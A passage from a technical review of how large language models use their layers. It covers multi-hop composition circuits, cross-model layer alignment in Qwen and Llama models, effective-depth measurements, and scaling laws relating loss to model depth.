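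They computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and on MQuAKE, whose questions each chain two to four facts. They used 20 random questions for each difficulty level and each number of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts in Llama 3.1 70B, or in the other Llama and Qwen models they tested.

A test on individual prompts gave a consistent result. The researchers replaced the vector at one position, after one layer, with an uninformative average, and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example, every token in the problem affected the answer until about the middle of the model, but not after that. If the model worked through the calculation in order, tokens needed for later steps should have kept affecting the answer for more layers, but they did not. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.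 The method can detect tokens being used in deeper layers, since it did so in models trained from scratch on arithmetic.

The result rules out a large shift toward later layers on these questions, to the extent that 20 examples per level allow. For three reasons, it doesn't establish that the models do no composition.

One is that the score omits the position at which the model chooses the answer's first token, because the dividing point between "earlier" and "later" positions lies in the answer. On a multi-hop question, the model may combine the hops at that omitted position. If the answer is "Yoko Ono", a model that has already been given "Yoko" can predict "Ono" without working anything out.

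The score also measures the average position of the layers in use, not their number. Suppose an easy question depends equally on layers 20 to 40, and a hard one on layers 10 to 40. The hard question uses ten more layers but has a lower score, 25 compared with 30.

Harder problems may not require more depth per token. The solution to a hard MATH problem usually has more written steps, but each step could be as simple as one in an easy problem.

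Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with three tasks: HellaSwag, GSM8K and problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They also concluded that harder tasks don't use more depth. One of their measures is the layer at which the average cosine turns from negative to positive. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, which has 64 layers, this happened at layer 43 on HellaSwag and layer 46 on both mathematics tasks. In the 14-billion base model, which has 48 layers, it happened at layer 27 on HellaSwag and layer 30 on both mathematics tasks. These differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if mathematics used slightly more depth. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable, and one based on the logit lens gave 20, 1 and 24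 for a single small model on the three tasks, so I would not put much weight on the presence or absence of a three-layer shift.

Curth and colleagues designed a more controlled test. They argue that earlier studies defined difficulty loosely and pooled their measurements over many answer tokens. Each story in their test links two to ten family relations ("John has a sister named Elizabeth") and ends just before a one-word answer such as "daughter", so the final step has to happen in a single forward pass. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories for each number of relations.

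In most of the smaller models, logit-lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. Another experiment changed one relation in a story, restored the original vector at a single layer and position, and checked whether the original answer returned. This shows at which layer information about the relation leaves its own token and at which layer it reaches the last token. With longer chains, the information generally left earlier. It also arrived earlier in stories made up mostly of siblings, but not in more varied ones.

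Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their use of depth. It still matters for the depth score, because a model that handles longer chains by starting earlier could use more layers without raising the score.

### Two-hop circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of composition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's feed-forward neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features drive which others on a given prompt. The graph this produces is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing the features' activity in that model.

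When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and led the model to name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, although a shortcut that bypasses it also operates.

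Csordás and colleagues knew of no evidence that a model uses the same mechanism sometimes to produce an output directly and sometimes as one step in a more complex calculation. Lindsey and colleagues seem to have found an example. For the expression (4 + 5) * 3, they found features for 4 + 5 that push the model toward answering 9 by default. When the context shows that a multiplication follows, the same features also feed a calculation that uses 9 as an intermediate value and ends at 27. However, the graph only suggests that this is a general strategy.

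The model can also store a result at one token and use it at later ones. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it often activated features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit". When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

These cases prove that such mechanisms exist, but not that they are common. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they drew their published examples from these successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can miss how the model selects which information to move.

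### Whether composition is finished by mid-network

The circuits contradict the broad claim that language models do not break problems into subproblems. They are still consistent with the finding that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B builds little on the results of earlier layers, because a two-step computation may be complete before the second half begins.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, provide layer numbers for a close relative, Llama 3 70B, which also has 80 layers. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first find the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then his spouse. To reduce the chance of shortcuts, they dropped questions that the model could answer with the song title or the word "performer" left out. They read each vector by inserting it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever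 entity the vector represents, a technique called Patchscopes. For questions that the model answered correctly, the steps appeared at these average depths:

| Step | Mean layer | Relative depth | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity first readable at the end of the first hop | 27.1 | 0.34 | 63% |
| Critical information first detected moving to the last token | 29.1 | 0.36 | 90% |
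| Final answer first readable at the last token | 30.7 | 0.38 | 86% |
| An attention sublayer first favours the predicted token | 56.3 | 0.70 | 22% |
| A feed-forward sublayer first favours the predicted token | 68.0 | 0.85 | 48% |

On these figures, the model has usually combined the two facts before layer 40, and the later layers turn the answer into a prediction. That would explain how the model can have two-hop circuits even though its late layers have little effect on one another.

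The early figures may be too early, however. After Patchscopes inserts a vector, the remaining layers process it further and could complete a hop that was still unfinished in the vector. Biran and colleagues also tried every insertion layer with three generated descriptions each, and recorded the first success. The hop could therefore be completed somewhat later than layer 31, perhaps past the middle of the model in some cases.

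The order of the steps is also less regular for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions in Llama 3 8B. On four-hop questions, the final answer was first readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject, at layer 5.6. They found no such inversion on two-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention sublayers select among them. If so, four hops need not take more layers than two, which would help explain the flat depth score on MQuAKE. However, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained on multi-hop questions handled later hops in deeper layers.

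Failures on two-step questions suggest why more late layers might not help. Biran and colleagues took questions for which Llama 3 70B could recall both facts but failed to combine them. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and resumed the computation from there. For 57–58% of the questions, at least one of the thousands of possible layer pairs produced the right answer. This figure is an upper bound on what the method could achieve in practice, since it assumes the best pair is chosen for each question. It still suggests that the model sometimes finds the bridge entity, which links the two facts, only after the layers that could look up the second fact have run.

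*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a different explanation. During training, a model learns to produce "John Lennon" as the answer to one question and to read it as the subject of another. The vector that makes the model write the name may not be one it can use to look up another fact. Under either explanation, the number of hops a model can manage depends on which layers can look up facts and in what form they receive the entity. Extra layers that only adjust the next-token probabilities would not increase the number of hops.

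## Whether larger Qwen 2.5 models spread the same work over more layers

Measurements inside a single model, such as those on Llama 3.1 70B, can't show whether a larger model uses its extra layers for new computations or for smaller steps through the same ones. Two studies compared Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Csordás and colleagues tried to predict a large model's residual stream from a small model's. Hu and colleagues measured effective depth in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth is the number of layers that do more than slightly adjust the current prediction.

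Both groups concluded that larger models spread the same kind of work over more layers. Other experiments partly support this, since early layers in one model tend to match early layers in another, and late layers tend to match late ones. The evidence that the extra layers add nothing new is much weaker, because none of these comparisons changes depth alone, and a linear map can hide differences that matter.

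### Predicting the 14B model from the 1.5B model

Csordás and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 28 × 48 = 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map that takes the small model's stream at layer m and predicts the large model's stream at layer l. Writing h for the small model's stream, H for the large model's and F for the map, the relative error is

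e(m, l) = |H(l) − F(h(m))| / |H(l)|

This is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a map that outputs only zeros. The method needs two models with the same tokenizer, so that their positions correspond. The models should also have been trained independently, because distillation could make one resemble the other. Training the maps took 80 GPU-days, or nearly an hour and a half per map, and the researchers tried only this one pair of models.

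The researchers reasoned that if the 14B model did something new, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model. About 28 of its 48 layers should then be predictable, leaving about 20 without a good counterpart. If the large model only made smaller changes at each layer, every layer should have a counterpart at about the same relative depth.

The errors were lowest between layers at the same relative depth. Layer 14 of the small model, halfway up, corresponds to layer 24 of the large one, and layer 21 corresponds to layer 36, so each small-model layer corresponds to about 1.7 large-model layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the 14B model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one than one that performs entirely new computations.

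The diagonal shows where the error is lowest, but not how low it is. By the researchers' reasoning, a large-model layer whose best match is still poor would be a sign of new computation. They report that some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but they don't say how much error would indicate new computation. Some of the error must also come from the difference in width. The small model's stream has 1,536 coordinates and the large model's has 5,120, so the output of a linear map from the small stream to the large one can vary in at most 1,536 of the large stream's directions.

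Relative error also gives little weight to small features. Suppose a map has an error of 0.30, and the small model also lacks a feature of the large model whose length is 5% of the large model's stream. If the error from the missing feature is at right angles to the existing error, the total is √(0.30² + 0.05²) = 0.304, an increase too small to notice on a plot. A feature of that size could still change which of two close candidates the model predicts as the next token.

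A linear map can predict the large model's representations perfectly from the small model's even when the two models have different geometries. Suppose the small model represents two concepts as (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the large model represents them as (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine between the concepts is 0.98 in the small model and 0 in the large one, but multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns the first pair into the second exactly. The maps therefore test whether the small model's stream contains the same information in a linearly readable form, which is a weaker condition than having the same geometry.

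### Could a diagonal arise without shared computation?

Neighbouring layers resemble each other closely. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between the residual streams at adjacent layers is often close to 1. If layer 24 of one model matches layer 14 of another, layers 23 and 25 will probably match layer 14 too, so a single match becomes a band. Two models that read the same tokens and predict the same next token should also have similar first layers and similar last layers. If the residual stream changes gradually in between, a layer-by-layer comparison of the two models could show a diagonal whatever the middle layers compute.

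Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested whether resemblance between neighbours is enough. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they found every text's ten nearest neighbours, meaning the other texts with the most similar vectors. They measured how many of these neighbours a layer of one model shared with a layer of another. Unlike the linear maps, this measure needs no training, and it depends more directly on geometry.

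Agreement was higher near the diagonal for every pair of models. To allow for the resemblance between adjacent layers, Wolfram and Schein compared each grid of scores with random versions built from blocks of 5 × 5 cells, which preserve local resemblance but scramble the diagonal. The largest p-value was 0.005, so the resemblance between adjacent layers is not enough to explain the pattern.

Their definition of "near the diagonal" is broad, however. In a comparison between an 80-layer model and a 32-layer one, it includes 49 of the 80 layers for each layer of the smaller model. The test can show that early layers correspond to early layers, but not whether the correspondence is stretched evenly across the larger model's depth.

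One of their examples shows that a text's nearest neighbours can differ more between layers of one model than between two models. For an article about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma agreed on six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common, and Gemma's neighbours changed in much the same way between layers 20 and 40. The layers match only loosely by relative depth, since layer 10 of 32 is at 0.31 and layer 20 of 42 is at 0.48.

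Shared inputs probably explain much of the match between early layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scrambled sentences align across models nearly as well as intact ones at the first layer, but less well at deeper layers. Alignment at deeper layers therefore seems to depend on more than which words the input contains.

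Shared training data is harder to rule out. The two Qwen models come from one developer and presumably learned from much of the same text. The 24 models in Wolfram and Schein's study come from five developers, so the pattern does not depend on a single company's dataset, but all five train on large amounts of web text.

### How evenly do the layers stretch?

Wolfram and Schein compared Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral 7B, which has 32. They found that the early layers matched almost one to one, while Llama's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral. The late layers all resembled one another, which made it harder to see which ones matched. Llama therefore does not appear to be an evenly stretched version of Mistral, in which layer 40 of Llama would match layer 16 of Mistral. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs the first 15 to 20 layers to parse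 its input, and that the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can abbreviate.

If this is right, most of a large model's extra layers are in the middle, so that would be the natural place to look for new computation. An average over the whole diagonal might miss it.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict every layer of one model from a learned weighted mixture of another model's layers. They did this for 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Much of the weight fell on layers at about the same relative depth as the predicted layer, but each prediction used a band of layers. When the two models had different depths, the correspondence between their middle layers shifted away from equal relative depth.

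They also tested a version that always paired layers at equal relative depth. A prediction succeeded if it was closer to the prompt's true vector than the prediction for any other prompt was. When predicting larger models from smaller ones, the fixed pairing succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the learned mixture, so equal relative depth is a fairly good but inexact rule. Making the mixture's weights the same for every prompt also reduced accuracy, so a layer may have somewhat different counterparts for different texts.

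Shah and Khosla (2025) provide the strongest evidence against inferring much from a diagonal. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, they compared Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They matched each layer to the layer in the other model that best predicted it linearly, and found no ordered correspondence, even between two Qwen models. Their method is close to that of Csordás and colleagues, but Shah and Khosla averaged the activations over each text's tokens, which may have blurred the differences between layers.

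Requiring every layer to take an equal share in the matching did produce a diagonal. But randomly reassigning the layers barely worsened the match. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 3B, the correlation between predicted and actual activations fell from 0.510 to 0.494.

Shah and Khosla also found that single layers of a shallow model spread over several layers of a deeper one, and took this as a sign that added depth refines and spreads computations. Their equal-share rule partly forces this result. If the small model has 28 layers and the large one has 48, each small-model layer holds 1/28 of the total, but each large-model layer can take only 1/48. Every layer of the small model must therefore match at least two layers of the large one, whatever the two models compute.

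*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared nearest neighbours in 23 language models and found that, at 87% of the models' depth, agreement between families rose with parameter count. This makes it unlikely that each large model develops its own geometry in its late layers, though large models could still share some structure that small ones lack.

### Effective depth from 1.5B to 32B

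Hu and colleagues asked whether the point at which a model switches from building features to adjusting its prediction moves as the model grows. They located this point in three ways:

- **Cosine:** the measure described earlier, the layer at which the average cosine turns positive.
- **Divergence:** the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens output and the final prediction drops below half its maximum.
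- **Overlap:** the first layer at which the top five tokens under the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

They number the layers from zero, so the effective depth ratio is the layer index plus one, divided by the number of layers. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, they obtained these layers, with the ratios in brackets:

| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
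|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

The cosine ratio stays between 0.69 and 0.75 while the number of layers more than doubles. Hu and colleagues infer that larger models contain more and more layers that don't contribute to building features. By the cosine criterion, the number of these layers grows from 7 in the smallest model to 17 in the largest. But the number of layers up to and including the transition also grows, from 21 to 47, so 26 of the 36 extra layers are in the part of the model that Hu and colleagues count as effective. The ratio would be expected to stay constant if the large model spread the small model's work over more layers, but it could also stay constant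 if the large model used its longer first part for new steps.

The three criteria also give different estimates of how much depth goes unused. In the 32B model, the cosine criterion puts the transition at layer 46, and the overlap criterion puts it at layer 60. Only three layers remain after layer 60, so the overlap criterion gives little evidence that much of the model's depth goes unused.

### Long chains of thought and harder tasks

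Some models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. If this training taught them to reason more deeply within each forward pass, the transition might move to a later layer. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text from its R1 model. By the cosine criterion, fine-tuning moved the transition in the 14B model by at most one layer on any of their three tasks. In the 32B model, the transition stayed at the same layer or moved up to four layers earlier.

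The reasoning models therefore show no sign of using more layers per token. Hu and colleagues attribute the models' better performance to longer reasoning in the text. However, the measurements only locate the transition, and training could have changed what the earlier layers compute without moving the transition.

The instruction-tuned models also help separate the effect of difficulty from that of task type. In all four, the cosine transition came three to five layers later on GSM8K than on the text-completion task HellaSwag. On the much harder problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it came one to three layers earlier than on GSM8K. If difficulty pushed computation into deeper layers, these problems should have produced the latest transition. The result agrees with the flat depth score on Llama, although shifts of a few layers are again weak evidence.

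### Does depth add precision and width add capability?

Hu and colleagues suggest that wider models gain new capabilities while deeper models mainly gain precision. Their data offer only a partial test. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, but the 7B model has 28 attention heads per layer and the 1.5B model has 12, so they differ in width but not depth. The cosine transition occurs at layer 20 in both models on GSM8K, but the divergence and overlap transitions each occur three layers later in the 7B model. Width therefore affects two of the three measures of effective depth, so depth alone can't explain the rise in those ratios from 1.5B to 32B.

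The 14B and 32B models come closest to a comparison of depth, since they have the same number of attention heads and the same stream width. But the 32B model has 2.3 times the parameters and only 1.3 times the layers, so its layers are also larger. Any new capability or added precision could come from having more layers or larger ones. A stable transition also doesn't show whether the model gained a new capability or more precision.

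Csordás and colleagues found a link between depth and benchmark scores after controlling for aspects of scale that included the width of the residual stream and of the feed-forward sublayers, which is some evidence against the proposal. The link doesn't prove that depth itself adds capability, because developers may also have trained their deeper models better. A pure refinement can also raise a benchmark score enough to look like a new ability.

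### A control that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would be to train two 28-layer models and two 48-layer models with the same width, data and training procedure but different random starting points, and then fit linear maps between them. The error of the map between the two 48-layer models would be a baseline for how much independently trained models differ at equal depth. Shared data, shared inputs and the similarity between neighbouring layers would affect this baseline too.

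If a 28-layer model predicted a 48-layer model about as well as the second 48-layer model did, that would support the stretching hypothesis. If its error were higher over some range of layers, those layers might be doing new computation. Comparing similarity tables would also show whether the models arranged the concepts in the same way, which the linear maps alone can't establish.

Detecting small but decisive differences would require a test of behavior. Researchers can insert the mapped vectors into the deeper model, run its remaining layers and check whether it still solves problems that the shallow model fails. They would have to repeat this test, called model stitching, at several insertion points, because after an early insertion the deeper model's remaining layers could still do the missing computation.

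A related test suggests that matching layers may be easier than transferring their function. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 1.55 million pairs of tokens, then generated answers by passing the mapped vectors through the second model's output matrix. This worked only for layers near the output. The test may underestimate how well the middle layers transfer, because a model's output matrix often can't decode that model's own intermediate vectors either.

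### Models above 100 billion parameters

The cross-model linear maps cover models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues measured models with up to 32 billion. The largest model Wolfram and Schein compared is Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues took measurements within Llama 3.1 405B, which appears to be the largest model studied this way. There seem to be no comparable measurements for DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, two other very large open models.

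Researchers do study models of this size layer by layer. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. The model carries four residual streams in parallel and learns how to mix them, so the usual cosine and layer-skipping measures would need some adapting. It has 43 layers, five fewer than Qwen 2.5 14B, so its larger size doesn't come from more layers.

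## How prediction error falls as layers are added in Chinchilla and Pythia models

Another way to find out what extra layers do is to measure how a model's prediction error falls as its depth grows, since different uses of depth should give curves of different shapes. The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, which is the average over a text of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

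In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) studied the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to find the best balance between model size and training data, and Pythia, a suite of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same dataset. They found that one part of the loss is roughly proportional to 1/depth, and concluded that most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging. Other explanations fit their data about as well, including some in which the extra layers do something new.

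### Three accounts of depth

In **compositional assembly**, each layer builds on earlier ones to reach a new level of abstraction, for instance from syntax to meaning to reasoning. A deeper model should resemble a shallower one at the same layer number, then add levels the shallower model lacks. Simple tokens should need only a few levels, so their vectors should stop changing early.

In **procedural assembly**, the residual stream follows a smooth path from input to output, and each layer takes a short, straight step along it. A deeper model takes smaller steps along the same path, and consecutive steps point in similar directions.

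In **ensemble averaging**, many layers approximate the same transformation with different errors, which partly cancel when the model adds the layers' contributions. The steps again shrink with depth, but consecutive steps don't have to point in similar directions.

Procedural assembly and ensemble averaging are both versions of the refinement hypothesis when comparing two models, because the deeper model comes closer to a result that the shallower one already approximates. Under either account, the geometry can still change within one model, since a smooth path can rearrange concepts along the way. Compositional assembly is the only account in which the extra layers add structure.

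### Residual networks as ensembles

The ensemble account comes from work on image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the output of a network whose layers add to their input, as transformer layers do. For three layers f₁, f₂ and f₃ and an input y₀, the output is

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

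Information can pass through each layer or around it, so n layers give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a layer removes half the paths. A network without such bypasses has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

Veit and colleagues tested this on a 110-layer network made of 54 modules, each with its own bypass. Deleting one module did not noticeably change the network's accuracy on small photographs, unless it was one of the few modules that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network without bypasses, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. As they deleted or shuffled more of the 54 modules, the error rose smoothly, as it does when an ensemble loses members. Most paths through the network cross 19 to 35 modules, but paths longer than about 20 modules contributed almost nothing to the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training.

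*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) replaced much of the depth with parallel functions. A 14-layer network with ten functions side by side in each block misclassified 6.42% of the photographs. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters misclassified 6.37% and 6.61%. An 8-layer version misclassified 7.37%, so the task still needed some depth.

Veit and colleagues say that these networks are not strict ensembles. The third layer, for example, acts on the sum of everything before it, and applying a nonlinear function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. The paths therefore can't contribute independently, even if the network still works when many of them are removed.

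### Steps through the Pythia models

To see how evenly language models use their layers, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream, as Gromov and colleagues did for blocks of layers. Liu's team used about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia 410M, the first and last of the 24 layers turned the stream by nearly 90°, while most of the middle layers turned it by roughly 26°.

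Each token has 24 such angles, and the tokens formed two clusters. The middle layers all turned the stream by similar amounts for 99.6% of the tokens and hardly changed it for the other 0.4%. The tokens that the researchers checked in the smaller cluster were the first tokens of their documents. The model has no earlier text to use when it processes them, so they are a special case rather than a sample of easy tokens, although the pattern looks like the early stopping that compositional assembly predicts.

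The first and last layers of the Pythia models turned the residual stream by about the same amount regardless of model depth. The average angle for the middle layers fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Contributions from neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path. Qwen 2.5 and Meta's OPT models showed broadly similar patterns, although OPT's last layer turned the stream only a little.

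The growing length of the stream accounts for part of this decline. If all contributions were equally long and at right angles to the stream, the average angle would fall by about 29% with each doubling of depth, compared with 50% if it fell in proportion to 1/depth. Deeper Pythia models also tend to be wider, so depth may not be the only cause. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* offers another possible reason for weak late layers: with the usual placement of normalization, the output's variance grows with depth, and deep layers change their input very little.

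The 99.6% figure makes the case against compositional assembly look stronger than it is. The angles measure how far each layer turns the stream, but a model could build a new feature at every layer while turning the stream by the same amount each time. Training also does not particularly favor leaving an easy token's vector unchanged, especially when later tokens may use it.

The weak correlation between neighbouring contributions is also ambiguous. Layers would add nearly unrelated vectors if each performed a different transformation, but they can also do so when they all approximate the same one, if each layer's error is much larger than the part it shares with the others. With a cosine of 0.05, for instance, the error would be about 4.4 times as long as the shared part. Over 22 layers, the shared parts would add up to 22 times the length of one shared part, and the errors, if unrelated,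 to only about 20 times that length.

### Separating depth from width in the loss

Liu and colleagues assumed that width, depth and training data each add a separate term to the loss:

loss = A/d^α + B/n^β + C/D^γ + E

d is the width, n the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants estimated by the fit. Estimating all seven unknowns required models that vary in width, depth and data, and few open families vary enough. The researchers used Chinchilla losses that an earlier replication study had reconstructed, left out the 40 highest and fitted the remaining 203.

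| Term | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Width (α) | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth (β) | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Training data (γ) | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The formula matched the losses to within 0.4% on average and did about as well on points held out from the fit. For example, suppose the depth term is 0.12 for a 24-layer model. At 48 layers, it would be 0.06 with an exponent of 1 and 0.052 with an exponent of 1.2. When the loss drops by 0.06, the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token rises by about 6%.

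The depth exponent is much less certain than the other two. Exponents of 0.9 and 1.5, one standard error either side of the estimate, would give depth terms of 0.064 and 0.042 at 48 layers. The exponent is uncertain partly because developers tend to increase width and depth together. If depth were always k times the width d and both exponents were 1, the two terms would combine into (A + B/k)/d, and no amount of data could separate A from B. Depth in the Chinchilla models grows roughly as width to the power 0.67, so the fit can separate the terms, but not very precisely.

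As a check, Liu and colleagues replaced n with n − 2, reasoning that the first and last layers behave differently, and got an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2. They also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data, which gave an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Resampling would normally give results centred near the original estimate of 1.2, with a spread similar to its uncertainty, so the wider interval is the safer guide. The omitted points came mostly from early in training, and omitting more of them made little difference to the exponents.

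In a follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) set the width and depth exponents to exactly 1 and the data exponent to 1/3, and fitted only the constants. The formula fitted both families well, but Liu and Gore describe the evidence on width and depth from Pythia as less conclusive. That part of the fit uses six models to determine three constants. They also considered the Farseer family, but its width is exactly proportional to its depth, so its losses can't be used to separate the width and depth terms.

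Under these exponents, the best use of a fixed computing budget leaves data, width and depth contributing to the avoidable loss in the ratio 3:2:1, so depth would account for only a sixth of it. Doubling the model's depth while narrowing it to keep the same number of parameters would lower the depth part from 1 to 0.5 and raise the width part from 2 to 2.83, increasing the avoidable loss by about 5%. Total loss is therefore a rather insensitive measure of what depth contributes.

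### Why averaging gives 1/depth

Suppose a model has to change the residual stream by a vector T, and each of its n layers estimates T and adds 1/n of that estimate. Layer l then adds (T + e_l)/n, where e_l is the error in its estimate.

1. The contributions add up to T + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n, so the model's error is the average of the layers' errors.
2. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², their sum has variance nσ², because the variances of independent quantities add.
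3. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error is σ/√n.
4. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, because its slope there is zero. The extra loss is therefore proportional to σ²/n, or 1/depth.

This would be refinement, like halving the scatter in the earlier example with three concepts. If all of that scatter came from independent layer errors, halving it would take four times as many layers. Doubling the layers would reduce how often the classifier confuses a and b from 15% to about 7%.

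If every layer made the same error, averaging would remove none of it. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for the mixed case:

error = C + (A − C)/n

In this formula, A is the average squared error of a single layer's estimate and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the error is 0.233 at 24 layers and 0.217 at 48, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 0.2.

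Peng and colleagues tested this on small models that had to find the two most relevant examples in a prompt and average their labels. With standard softmax attention, the loss approached its floor with an exponent close to 1 for every data distribution they tried. However, in their basic model every layer reads the same fixed examples and the output is an average over layers, so the design imposes the averaging. Versions closer to an ordinary transformer showed similar signs. On an easier task, copying the label of a single matching example, one layer was enough.

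The rule can hold even if the layers' errors are correlated. If the errors of neighbouring layers had a correlation of −0.2, in line with the cosine that Patrawala and colleagues measured between neighbouring contributions, and the errors of non-neighbouring layers were uncorrelated, the variance of the sum would be about 0.6nσ² instead of nσ². The loss would be lower at every depth but still proportional to 1/depth.

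### Why a smooth path gives 1/depth³

Procedural assembly predicts that error falls much more steeply with depth once training is complete. Suppose n layers follow a smooth path, and each covers 1/n of it in a straight step.

1. During one step, the direction of the path changes by an amount proportional to 1/n.
2. The length of the step is also proportional to 1/n, so the end of the step misses the path by an amount proportional to 1/n².
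3. If the n misses are independent, their sum is typically √n times as large as one of them, or proportional to 1/n^1.5.
4. Squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/n³.

In the illustrative case, doubling the layers from 24 to 48 would cut the depth term from 0.12 to 0.015. The exponent of 3 depends on the misses being independent. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to an error proportional to 1/n and a loss proportional to 1/n².

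An incompletely trained model also makes errors because its layers have not yet learned the right direction. In a model with n layers, each of these errors is proportional to the step length, 1/n. If the errors are independent, their total is proportional to √n/n = 1/√n, and the loss is proportional to the square of that, 1/n. A smooth process can therefore produce the same curve as averaging until training has removed these errors.

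### The teacher–student test

Liu and colleagues tested both derivations on small residual networks without attention. A teacher network with 128 layers and fixed random weights produced target probabilities, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to match them. All the networks had a width of 32, so width could not limit the students.

The stream followed a smooth path when all the teacher's layers had the same weights, but moved more like a random walk when each layer had its own random weights. No student with fewer layers could follow that walk step by step. The researchers also gave some students a more accurate kind of layer, which estimates the midpoint of a step and computes the step's direction from there. This should help on a smooth path but not when layers only average.

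| Teacher | Student | Expected exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every layer | Ordinary, early in training | 1 | About 1 |
| Same weights in every layer | Ordinary, fully trained | 3 | About 3 |
| Same weights in every layer | Midpoint layers | 5 | About 4 |
| Independent weights | Ordinary | 1 | About 1 |
| Independent weights | Midpoint layers | 1 | About 1 |

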